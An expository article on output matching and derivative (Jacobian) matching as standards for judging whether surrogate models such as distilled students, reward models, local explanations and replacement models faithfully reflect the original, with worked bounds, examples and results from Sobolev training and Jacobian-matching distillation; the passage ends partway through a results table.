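# Output matching and derivative matching as standards for faithful surrogates of AI systems

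## What a surrogate is for, and two ways to call it faithful

In machine learning, a surrogate is a model that people use in place of something else, the original, to predict, explain or optimise it. The original is usually also a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a standard arrangement in which engineers fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the answers of a more complex one, the teacher, so that a user can reason with the simple model instead of querying the complex one. Sometimes the original is not a program, as when a company fits a network to people's judgements of chatbot answers. A surrogate can also be an existing model that nobody fitted to the original. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) treated open language models as surrogates for closed ones, whose makers reveal at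 most the log-probabilities of a few likely next words.

People usually study or run a surrogate to draw conclusions about the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, states that an explanation drawn from a surrogate primarily explains the surrogate, and holds for the original only if the surrogate is faithful.

"Faithful" could mean that the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original, or that its outputs change in the same way as the original's when the input changes. The difference matters once somebody intervenes by deliberately changing an input, an activation (one of the intermediate numbers a network computes) or the whole range of inputs the model receives. A conclusion about the effect of an intervention carries over from the surrogate to the original when it is true of both.

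Four kinds of surrogate come up again and again in work on AI systems.

| Surrogate | Original | Are the original's derivatives observable? | Conclusion people draw | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student: a network trained to imitate another, usually larger one | The teacher network | Yes, with access to its weights; otherwise only by estimate | The student behaves as the teacher would, so it can take the teacher's place | Change the inputs and compare the two responses |
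| Learned reward model: a network fitted to human ratings or comparisons | The true reward, meaning what people actually want | No; people can only supply sample judgements | Behaviour that scores higher is better | Optimise behaviour against the reward model, then measure the true reward |
| Local explanation: a simple formula, often linear, for the neighbourhood of one input | A model's behaviour near that input | Yes, with access to the weights and continuous inputs; otherwise only by estimate | This feature drove the prediction | Change or remove the feature and rerun the original |
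| Replacement model: a copy of a network with more interpretable parts in some layers | The network, or one of its layers | Yes, layer by layer | The network reaches its answer by these steps | Suppress or boost an internal activation in both and compare the effects downstream |

Unlike the other three surrogates, the reward model approximates something nobody can differentiate, because a true reward has no weights and no formula. For the other three, an engineer who has the original's weights can use software to compute its exact derivatives.

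### Outputs, slopes and Jacobians

A model takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns an output f(x). The output may be one number, such as the probability that a borrower defaults, or many, such as a score for each of 1,000 image labels. A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from the desired one. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, called parameters, until the average loss is low.

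The derivative of a function of one variable is the slope of its graph. A function of many variables has one slope per variable, which you find by changing that variable and holding the others fixed. The list of these slopes is the gradient. If the function has many outputs, each has its own gradient, and stacking the gradients gives a matrix called the Jacobian, written J_f(x).

The Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change d in the input:

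f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J_f(x) d

The formula multiplies each slope by the size of the move along that input and adds up the results. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that a network with D inputs and k outputs has a Jacobian of D times k numbers, whatever its internal architecture. A small student and a huge teacher therefore have Jacobians of the same size, so we can subtract one from the other.

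### The two criteria

Write f for the original and g for the surrogate. Output matching means fitting or judging the surrogate by

average over x of |f(x) − g(x)|²

and derivative matching means fitting or judging it by

average over x of ‖J_f(x) − J_g(x)‖²

where the double bars with the square mean "square every entry of the matrix and add them all up". Smaller is better in both cases.

Output matching is older and much more common than derivative matching. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 papers from 1995 to 2024 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. Some researchers count how often the two models choose the same answer, while others compare whole probability distributions.

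Both averages depend on which inputs go into them, and this is easy to forget. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, separates the distribution of inputs used to fit a surrogate from the distribution used to evaluate it. In one of his experiments, simple surrogates for a small classifier had a mean squared disagreement of 0.0536 over the neighbourhoods on which he tested them. Close to the very inputs they were meant to explain, the figure was 0.1094, about double. Burger also warns against reading agreement as accuracy, since a surrogate that copies its original well copies the original's mistakes too. (For a reward model the warning lapses, because there the original is the truth one would like to know.)

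Derivative matching is seldom used alone. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) add the derivative term to the ordinary output loss. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that a surrogate can match every slope and still differ from the original by a constant, which is a good reason to keep both terms.

The size of the Jacobians is another obstacle. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so a classifier with 1,000 labels has a Jacobian of about 150 million entries for each image. The usual remedy is to compare the two Jacobians only along random directions. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises the difference between J_f(x)v and J_g(x)v. Averaged over many draws of v, this penalty equals the full penalty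 up to a constant factor.

Some researchers report a similarity instead of a distance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses Jacobian alignment, which treats each Jacobian as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The cosine ignores length, so a surrogate that responded exactly twice as strongly as its original to every small change would still score 1.

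### Intervention error

Neither formula is quite what the user of a surrogate wants to know. Someone who plans to change x to x + d wants the surrogate to predict the resulting change in the original. The shortfall is the intervention error:

|[f(x + d) − f(x)] − [g(x + d) − g(x)]|

For this purpose, output matching and derivative matching are useful to the extent that they keep this quantity small.

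A toy case shows why the answer is not obvious. The original is f(x) = x², and the surrogates are four straight lines. At the starting point, x = 1, the original's output is 1 and its slope is 2.

| Surrogate | Output at x = 1 | Slope | Intervention error for d = 0.1 | Intervention error for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 2x − 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 2x + 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.01 | 9 |
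| 5x − 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.29 | 0 |

The line 2x + 5 gets the output badly wrong but predicts changes as well as 2x − 1, because a constant offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Both lines do well for the small step and fail for the large one, because a line has a constant slope, while the slope of x² rises from 2 to 8 between x = 1 and x = 4. The rate at which a derivative changes is the curvature, and it limits how far a slope at one point can be extrapolated. The line 5x − 4 has the worst slope of the four at x = 1, but it matches the original's output at both ends of the large step, so it predicts that change perfectly.

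Rearranging the formula helps explain the last case. The intervention error is the output gap at x + d minus the output gap at x. If the surrogate's outputs are close to the system's at both points, the error must be small. Problems arise when x + d is off-distribution, meaning outside the range of inputs used to fit the surrogate, or when d is so small that even a slight output gap is large compared with the change of interest.

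How much error is acceptable in a surrogate depends on the conclusion we want to draw from it. The line x gets the effect of the small step wrong by half, but it is accurate enough to tell us whether the output would rise or fall.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines the "infidelity" of an explanation that gives each input feature a weight. To measure it, they change the input, use the weights to predict the change in the model's output, and average the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. This is a squared intervention error for a linear surrogate, and they explicitly contrast it with asking an explanation to reproduce the function's values. When the input is changed one feature at a time and the changes shrink towards zero, the explanation with the least infidelity is the gradient, so derivative matching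 is the small-step limit of matching interventions.

Other tests of faithfulness can disagree with this one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two tests that start from a list of supposedly important words. One test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and the other deletes them and checks how far it falls. They show that any two of the three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. An auditor's choice of criterion therefore partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

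Some recent work reports agreement in outputs and agreement under intervention as separate results. Chlenski and colleagues call the first "prediction fidelity" and the second "attribution fidelity", and compute each as a squared correlation between two models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate for a network only if, among other conditions, the rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's, and the rule still matches the network after an intervention that leaves only the components the rule names.

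### Derivatives with respect to what?

All the derivatives so far are with respect to a model's inputs or, where the original is a single layer, the activations that enter the layer. Elsewhere in machine learning, "gradient matching" often means matching the gradients used in training, which are those of the loss with respect to the parameters. Some methods do this to compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples, for instance. Matching these gradients concerns how a model would change with further training, and does not directly show how the finished model would respond to a different input. Parameters are also hard to compare across models, because a student and a teacher may have different numbers of them. Even two networks of identical shape, as Srinivas and Fleuret observe, can have different weights and the same input Jacobian, for example if one has the same hidden neurons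 in another order.

Text poses a further difficulty because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so there is no small step over which to measure a slope. Han and colleagues likewise point out that the mathematics of gradients does not extend to explanation methods that switch features on and off.

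One way around this is to use embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into, because the output varies smoothly with them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for mapping a language model's computation, traces influence back to token embeddings. However, a small step away from an embedding generally leads to a vector that belongs to no token, so the slope describes a change that no edit to the text could produce.

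The alternative is to use finite differences, which means changing the input by a definite amount, rerunning the model and recording how much the output changes. Czarnecki and colleagues mention this as a way to approximate derivatives when the original model is a black box. Chlenski and colleagues apply it to text by deleting one sentence or one word at a time. A deletion must remove at least one token, so comparing two models this way measures intervention error directly, without using derivatives.

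### Small, large, internal and optimised changes

Derivatives are best at predicting the effects of small changes. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the Jacobian predicts the effect of a change exactly within one piece, but a piece may be too narrow to contain the changes people care about.

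Deleting a word, blanking out part of an image and setting an applicant's income to the average are all large changes. With changes this large, curvature matters, and so does the chance that the altered input is unlike anything in the surrogate's training data.

A surrogate may have no part that corresponds to the internal activation a researcher wants to change. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore requires two dictionaries before testing begins, one that translates the original's internal states into the surrogate's and another that translates each intervention on the surrogate into an intervention on the original. The claim of faithfulness also depends on how severe the test is. In one of Asiaee's examples, the tester replaces each internal variable, with probability p, by its value from a run on another input. Passing at p = 0.5 supports a different and much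 stronger claim than passing the mild test at p = 0.1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the point by treating every explanation as a surrogate built to answer a chosen distribution of questions, some about what a system does when left alone and others about what it would do under intervention.

A replacement model can be built to match the original model's outputs automatically. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their replacement model so that it gives exactly the original's outputs on the prompt under study. They therefore have to perturb both models to find out whether the mechanisms agree, a property they call "mechanistic faithfulness".

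Optimisation is also an intervention, even though nobody chooses the change by hand. When engineers train a chatbot against a reward model, its answers drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates by mistake. The new inputs are therefore a biased sample of the surrogate's errors. Deleting words from a prompt according to a fixed rule introduces no such bias. Optimisation methods also differ in what they use from the surrogate. A search that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score uses only the surrogate's outputs, while gradient ascent relies on its derivatives at every step.

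## What agreement in outputs implies about derivatives, and the reverse

The straight lines that stood in for x² matched it at only one or two points. A surrogate can stay close to its original at every input and still have useless slopes. Take the original f(x) = x and the surrogate

g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so the curves look identical on an ordinary graph. But f has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 1 + 2 cos(200x), which ranges from −1 to 3 because differentiating the sine term multiplies its height by 200. On a third of the line, the two slopes have opposite signs.

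| Starting point | Step | Change in f | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0030 |
| 0.0157 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0010 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.0157 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 |

For a change of a thousandth in x, g predicts three times the true effect at the first starting point. At the second, a short distance along the line, it predicts an effect of about the right size but in the wrong direction. For a step of 0.5, g is wrong by about 1 per cent from either starting point. The error could not exceed 4 per cent from any starting point, because the ripple contributes at most 0.01 at each end.

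If we halve the height of the ripple and double its frequency, the output error halves, but the slope still swings between −1 and 3. We can repeat this until the output error is as small as we like, so output accuracy alone guarantees nothing about derivatives at a point.

If the outputs of f and g differ by at most 0.01, then the average slope of g over a window of width w, [g(x + w) − g(x)]/w, differs from that of f by at most 0.02/w. A finite difference of g over a wide enough window is therefore accurate even where the derivative of g is far from that of f.

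### Two bounds on the intervention error

The output gap is h = f − g. For a step d of length r, the intervention error is |h(x + d) − h(x)|, which we can bound in two ways.

Suppose first that the outputs agree to within e0 at both ends of the step. In the worst case the gap is +e0 at one end and −e0 at the other, so

intervention error ≤ 2·e0

whatever the length of the step.

Suppose instead that the derivatives agree to within e1 at the starting point, and that the slope of h changes at a rate of at most B along the way. After a distance s, the slope of h in the direction of travel is at most e1 + B·s. Adding up these slopes from s = 0 to s = r gives

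intervention error ≤ e1·r + (B/2)·r²

With e0 = 0.01, e1 = 0.1 and B = 2, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Step length r | Bound from outputs | Bound from derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

The output and derivative bounds cross at r = 0.1. If the original changes by about as much as its input does, then at r = 0.01 the output bound is twice the size of the effect, so we cannot be sure of the effect's direction. The derivative bound is 11 per cent of the effect. At r = 0.5, the output bound is 4 per cent of the effect and the derivative bound is 60 per cent.

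Better derivatives move the crossing point only a limited distance. Even if the slopes match perfectly at the starting point (e1 = 0), the bounds cross at r = 2√(e0/B), which is 0.14 with these numbers. Beyond that distance, curvature alone makes the bound from derivative matching looser than the bound from output matching.

Matched derivatives are therefore the better standard for small changes, and matched outputs are better for large ones, provided that the outputs also match at x + d. That condition is hard to check if x + d is off-distribution. The derivative bound requires no measurement at x + d, but it does require B, a bound on the curvature of f − g. That curvature can be as large as the sum of the curvatures of f and g, and the surrogate's builder controls only the curvature of g.

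Both bounds describe the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller. In the sine example, a step of one full ripple (about 0.031) produces no intervention error because the gap is the same at both ends. Training losses are averages over inputs, but e0 has to hold at the particular inputs involved, so a low average loss does not give a value for e0.

### When close outputs force close slopes

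The ripple escapes detection by bending very sharply. If the error cannot bend sharply, close outputs do force close derivatives, by a result known as the Landau-Hadamard inequality. For an error h on the whole real line,

max|h′|² ≤ 2 · max|h| · max|h″|

where h′ is the slope of h and h″ is its curvature. Niculescu and Buşe (2003), in *The Hardy-Landau-Littlewood Inequalities with Less Smoothness*, trace the subject to work by Edmund Landau in 1914 and give a short proof. Its idea is to look a distance t to either side of a point x. If h had constant slope, h(x + t) − h(x − t) would be exactly 2t·h′(x), and curvature can spoil this by at most t²·max|h″|. The difference itself cannot exceed 2·max|h|. Hence

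|h′(x)| ≤ max|h|/t + (t/2)·max|h″|

for every t, and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the inequality.

Niculescu and Buşe also give a physical interpretation. A particle that always stays inside a small ball and is subject only to weak forces can never move fast, because a fast particle would leave the ball before a weak force could turn it round. Similarly, an error that stays small and whose slope changes slowly cannot become steep.

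With e0 = 0.01 and B = 2, as above, the inequality caps the slope error at √0.04 = 0.2. A surrogate with that output accuracy and that curvature everywhere would thus have fairly good derivatives even without derivative matching, and lowering e1 to 0.1 would only halve the worst-case slope error. The ripple's curvature reaches 0.01 × 200² = 400, which gives a cap of about 2.8, and its actual slope error is 2. No smaller bound holds in general. *The Case of Equality in Landau's Problem* (Hagerty and Nag, 2005) describes the curves that reach the limit, which are chains of parabolic arcs whose second derivative alternates between two opposite values.

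Only the error has to be smooth, so the original can bend by any amount if the surrogate bends with it. The inequality also has a version for squared errors, which is closer to what training minimises. Niculescu and Buşe credit Hardy and Littlewood with proving in 1932 that the inequality holds on the whole line, with the constant 1 in place of 2, when h, h′ and h″ are measured by the square root of their integrated squares.

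The guarantee weakens near the edge of the data. On a half-line, where a point at the edge has neighbours on one side only, the constant rises from 2 to 4. On a finite interval, no inequality of this form can hold. For example, an error that rises in a straight line from −0.01 to 0.01 across an interval has no curvature, yet its slope is 0.02 divided by the interval's width. The slope error is therefore 0.02 for a feature that varies by 1 in the data, but it can be 20 for a feature that varies by only 0.001, even though the outputs are just as close.

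### From slopes back to outputs

Matching derivatives everywhere has a simpler consequence. The change in the gap over a step is the sum of its slopes along the way:

h(x + d) − h(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇h(x + td) · d dt

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and t runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at its end. If f and g have equal slopes along the whole path, the integral is zero, so their outputs differ by a constant and the intervention error is zero. If the slopes agree to within e1 all along the path, as gradient ascent on a surrogate requires, the error is at most e1·r, with no curvature term. With e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.01, this bound is tighter than the output bound up to r = 0.2, twice as far as the bound from matching slopes at the start alone.

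When slopes match, the surrogate's output error is guaranteed to be the same at two inputs only if a path of matched slopes connects them. If the data form two separate clusters, a surrogate may match every slope inside both and still be too high by 1 in one cluster and too low by 1 in the other. Its prediction of the effect of moving an input from one cluster to the other is then off by 2.

Training uses a finite list of inputs, and matching derivatives at isolated points constrains a surrogate very little. For example, the gap h(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) has slope 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number. A surrogate with this gap matches the original's derivative at 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the gap grows by 1 from each whole number to the next. Matching outputs at the same points would expose this error. However, both checks would miss a gap of c·sin²(πx), which has zero value and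 zero slope at every whole number and equals c halfway between them, for any c.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs and any values and gradients chosen independently at those inputs, some ReLU network has those values and gradients. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that an idealised form of gradient descent fits a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network to any given outputs and directional derivatives, as long as the inputs are far enough apart. A network can therefore have zero training loss on both outputs and derivatives and still make large intervention errors between the training points. A gradient at a single input is even weaker evidence. Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026) that it is uninformative about differentiable functions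 in general unless their gradients and curvature are limited.

Over a whole region, the derivative can no longer be chosen freely. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous but false derivative of f, every smooth model must differ from either f or that false derivative by at least a fixed amount somewhere in the region. The ripple is consistent with this theorem because its slope doesn't converge to any one false derivative as the ripple gets finer, but oscillates around the true slope ever faster.

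### Directions in which the data never vary

The straight-line error on a narrow interval is most extreme when the interval has zero width. If a feature never changes in the data, or changes only in a fixed relation to other features, even an exact output match on that data does not constrain the surrogate's slope in directions where the data does not vary.

This is thought to be normal for high-dimensional data. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images. A surrogate with the wrong slope along this surface will eventually give wrong outputs, because the data vary in those directions, but comparing outputs on the data won't reveal a wrong slope in directions that leave the surface, because there are no data there.

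*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses the example of a bank that discriminates by gender to illustrate the problem. The bank's classifier computes a score from an applicant's gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and turns the score into a probability, so gender dominates the gradient. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is 0 for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so income and taxes now dominate the gradient.

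The new classifier's gradient correctly describes how it responds to each feature separately. If income rises by 1 and taxes rise by 0.4, as the tax law requires, the score rises by 0.1 in both classifiers. Changing the applicant's gender also moves both scores equally. But if income rises by 0.01 and taxes stay the same, the old score rises by 0.001 and the new one by about 4. As a surrogate for the old classifier, the new one therefore gives exactly the right conclusions about changes that follow the tax rule, but can be wrong by a factor of thousands about changes that break it.

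The general theorem in the paper covers curved surfaces. Near the surface, d coordinates describe an input's position along it and D − d coordinates describe how far the input lies off it, where D is the number of values in each input. The construction multiplies each off-surface coordinate by any chosen slope and adds the results to the original function. On the surface those coordinates are zero, so the outputs do not change, but the gradient in the off-surface directions can be set to anything. Since d is usually far smaller than D, one can choose nearly the whole gradient. Anders and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling, for any target gradient there is a classifier that has exactly the original outputs on the data and a gradient whose mean squared distance from the target is at most d/D. For images of 3,072 numbers on a 30-dimensional surface, this bound would be about 0.01.

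No such formula is available for a real image classifier, so Anders and colleagues trained the manipulated networks instead, using three standard collections of small images. They penalised each new network for departing from the original's outputs and for having a gradient map that differed from a picture of the number 42. A gradient map shows the gradient as an image, with the most influential pixels brightest. On test images, the new maps closely resembled this picture. The mean squared difference in output probabilities was around 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

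This weakness exists even without deliberate manipulation. Anders and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not determine the off-surface part of the gradient, so that part is essentially random. A student and a teacher trained on the same images without manipulation could therefore have very different Jacobians but give the same outputs on every image they are shown.

Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary, which they estimate from each image's nearest neighbours or with a second network. After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. For surrogates, this suggests comparing only the projected Jacobians, which is sensible if the planned interventions stay on the surface. Blanking out part of a photograph moves it off the surface, so the discarded part of the gradient may matter most, and the surrogate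 needs training or testing on the altered images.

### Curvature, and the kinks in ReLU networks

Anders and colleagues changed the network and kept the images. A year earlier, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) had changed the images instead. They searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would leave a trained image classifier's output unchanged but turn its gradient map into that of an unrelated photograph.

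For each of several ways of computing such maps, they ran the search on 100 pairs of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gradient descent adjusted the pixels of one image to reduce both the distance between its map and the other image's map and any change in the classifier's output. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, and the classifier gave them all the same labels as before. The typical change in its output was about 0.001, yet the altered images' maps closely resembled those of the other images in their pairs.

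This is direct evidence about B. The gradient of a standard classifier can change direction completely between two images that look identical, so a surrogate that matches it perfectly at one may have the wrong gradient at the other. However, Dombrowski and colleagues searched for worst-case changes to the image, and a random change of the same size may alter the gradient less.

They trace the effect to the shape of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient always stands at right angles to that surface, so it can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. Their theorem limits the change in the gradient's direction to the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. The theorem applies to networks built from softplus units, which are ReLU units with the corner rounded off:

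softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

A larger β makes the corner sharper and raises the upper bound on curvature proportionally. ReLU units correspond to infinite β, so they have no such bound.

B is easy to mismeasure for a ReLU network, because the network's slope changes only at its creases. Suppose the sine ripple is replaced with a zigzag of height 0.01 whose slope alternates between 2 and −2, which a ReLU network can produce over any bounded range. The surrogate's outputs are still within 0.01 of the original's, and its slope is always either 3 or −1, but software that computes its second derivative will return zero at practically every input. With B = 0, the Landau-Hadamard inequality would appear to show that the slopes match. The inequality does not apply, because it requires the slope to change at a limited rate and the zigzag's slope jumps at each crease.

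For piecewise flat functions one has to count the creases. If a step of length r crosses creases of the output gap at distances s₁, s₂ and so on, and its slope jumps there by at most J₁, J₂ and so on, the derivative bound becomes

intervention error ≤ e1·r + J₁(r − s₁) + J₂(r − s₂) + …

If a step ends before the first crease, only the first term applies. A long step through a deep network may cross many creases, some of which partly cancel, and the bound is then usually too loose to be useful.

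Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the gradient on a softened copy of the network that uses softplus units, with β around 1, in place of ReLU units. On the manipulated images, this restored maps close to the originals. They prove that for a one-layer network, the softened gradient equals the average of the ordinary gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, much like measuring the ripple's slope over a wide window. But the softened gradient is the gradient of a different function. The softened copy is a surrogate, chosen for its low curvature, and its derivatives are a better guide to moderate changes in the input than to very small ones.

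### What networks can represent and learn

None of these failures comes from an inability of neural networks to match derivatives. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White showed in 1990 that a network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together, as closely as one likes, on a bounded region. Their result required the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, to be smooth and to have some derivative whose absolute value has a finite, non-zero integral. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) relaxed this requirement. To match derivatives up to order m, it is enough for the activation function to be bounded, not constant, and m times continuously differentiable.

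ReLU units fail these conditions because they have a corner and grow without limit. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can still approximate any continuously differentiable function along with its gradient. The result does not extend to higher derivatives, because those of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist.

Ordinary training on outputs can also find the right derivatives, given enough data. *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives* (White, Hornik and colleagues, 1991) combined the approximation theorems with results from statistics to show that networks can learn to approximate both a function and its derivatives. *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* (1992) proves that least-squares fitting, which is plain output matching, converges to the true function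 and its derivatives if the number of hidden units and the size of the training set increase together. This is consistent with the Landau-Hadamard inequality, because a network that is not too large for its data has little capacity to produce fine ripples between the training points. But the theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and it does not guarantee correct derivatives in directions in which the data never vary.

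Matching derivatives also seems to require a larger network. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen, 2019) gives a number of weights sufficient to approximate any function of d inputs that has n bounded derivatives. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, about ε^(−d/n) weights are enough for an error of ε in the outputs, and about ε^(−d/(n−1)) are enough for the same error in outputs and gradients together. For four inputs, two bounded derivatives and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 100 and 10,000. They cover the hardest functions of this kind, and a particular teacher may be much easier to copy. Still, engineers usually choose a student for its small size, and a student large enough to match its teacher's outputs may be too small to match the teacher's gradients as well.

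## Training a student to match a teacher's derivatives

Distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher's answers, began as pure output matching. Its standard form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit z_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

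At the usual temperature of T = 1, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 5, they give about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same, but the small probabilities become large enough to affect training. Hinton and colleagues wanted this because the small probabilities show how a teacher generalises. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

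The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, on the loss

T² · Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i) + a small multiple of the ordinary loss on the true labels

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The factor T² compensates for the way a high temperature shrinks the training signal. As T grows, the first term approaches a multiple of the squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has an average of zero.

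Output matching of this kind can generalise surprisingly well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a larger network that made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single offset in the trained student, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. However, the loss contains no derivatives with respect to the input.

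### Sobolev training

In 2017, Czarnecki and colleagues added one. For a teacher f and a student g, their loss is

Σ over training inputs x of [ ℓ(g(x), f(x)) + ℓ₁(∇g(x), ∇f(x)) ]

where ℓ and ℓ₁ are any two measures of error. They named the method Sobolev training, after the mathematical spaces in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

The main advantage of matching derivatives is that each input gives the student more information. Determining a linear function of d inputs requires its values at d + 1 points, or its value and gradient at just one. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so one training input could in principle determine a whole piece. The actual reduction in training inputs is hard to calculate because the pieces of a real network share parameters.

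A full Jacobian requires a separate gradient for each of the k outputs. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random vector v of length 1, using its entries to weight the outputs, and adding up the results. That leaves one number per network, and they compare the gradients of the two numbers. Averaged over all v, the squared difference between these gradients is ‖J_f − J_g‖²/k, so the shortcut estimates the full penalty up to a constant. (Olah's random vector, described earlier, combines the inputs instead of the outputs.)

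The derivative term also makes each training step longer. Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get its outputs, then works backwards through the same operations to find how the loss depends on each weight. Sobolev training needs one backward pass to get the student's input gradient, then a second through all the earlier operations, including the first backward pass, to find how the mismatch in gradients depends on each weight. The teacher needs only the first backward pass because its weights are fixed.

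A student with one hidden unit computes g(x) = w₂·s(w₁x + b), where s is the activation function, and its slope is w₁w₂·s′(w₁x + b). The second pass differentiates this slope with respect to w₁, w₂ and b, which brings in the second derivative s″. For a ReLU unit, s″ is zero everywhere except at the crease. The derivative term therefore contributes no gradient for b, which shifts the crease along the x-axis.

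*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) lists the longer training time as a drawback of the method and warns that a badly weighted derivative term can slow convergence or reduce accuracy.

Czarnecki and colleagues first tested the method on seven standard functions of two variables, with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. It cut the test error substantially on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. On the seventh, Ackley's function, ordinary training did better until there were enough points to capture the many small bumps on the function's surface. The method failed there because the surface curves so sharply that a slope measured on the side of a bump describes only that bump.

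"Sobolev Training for Neural Networks" next distilled agents that played three Atari games into smaller networks, using up to 100,000 recorded frames. On frames from other episodes, the Sobolev students chose the teacher's action more often and gave action probabilities closer to the teacher's, especially when data were scarce. The improvement was small on Pong, where the choice of action rarely matters. These results show that training on derivatives helped the students match the teacher's outputs, but they don't measure how well the students' derivatives matched the teacher's.

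In a third experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues split an image classifier into parts and trained the lower parts with "synthetic gradients", a small surrogate model's estimates of the gradient that the rest of the network would send back. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier reached 88.5 per cent accuracy when the surrogate was fitted only to true gradients, 93.2 per cent when it was fitted only to the value of the loss and then differentiated, and 93.5 per cent when it was fitted to both. Matching outputs was thus enough to produce useful derivatives. The comparison slightly favours output matching, though, because the lower layers were training at the same time and could adapt to whatever the surrogate handled well.

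### Jacobian matching with few images

A year later, Srinivas and Fleuret tried the idea on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 500 training images per class. Their nine-layer teacher trained on all the images and reached 64.78 per cent accuracy. They trained four-layer students on part of the data, using a loss with up to three equally weighted terms: the ordinary loss on the labels, the squared difference in logits, and the squared difference in Jacobians. To save computation, they used only one row of the Jacobian, the gradient of the logit for the correct class.

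| Student's training loss | 1 image per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.69 | 13.9 | 20.03 | 37.6 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels and Jacobians | 6.78 | 23.94 | 32.03 | 45.71 | 51.47 | 53.44 |
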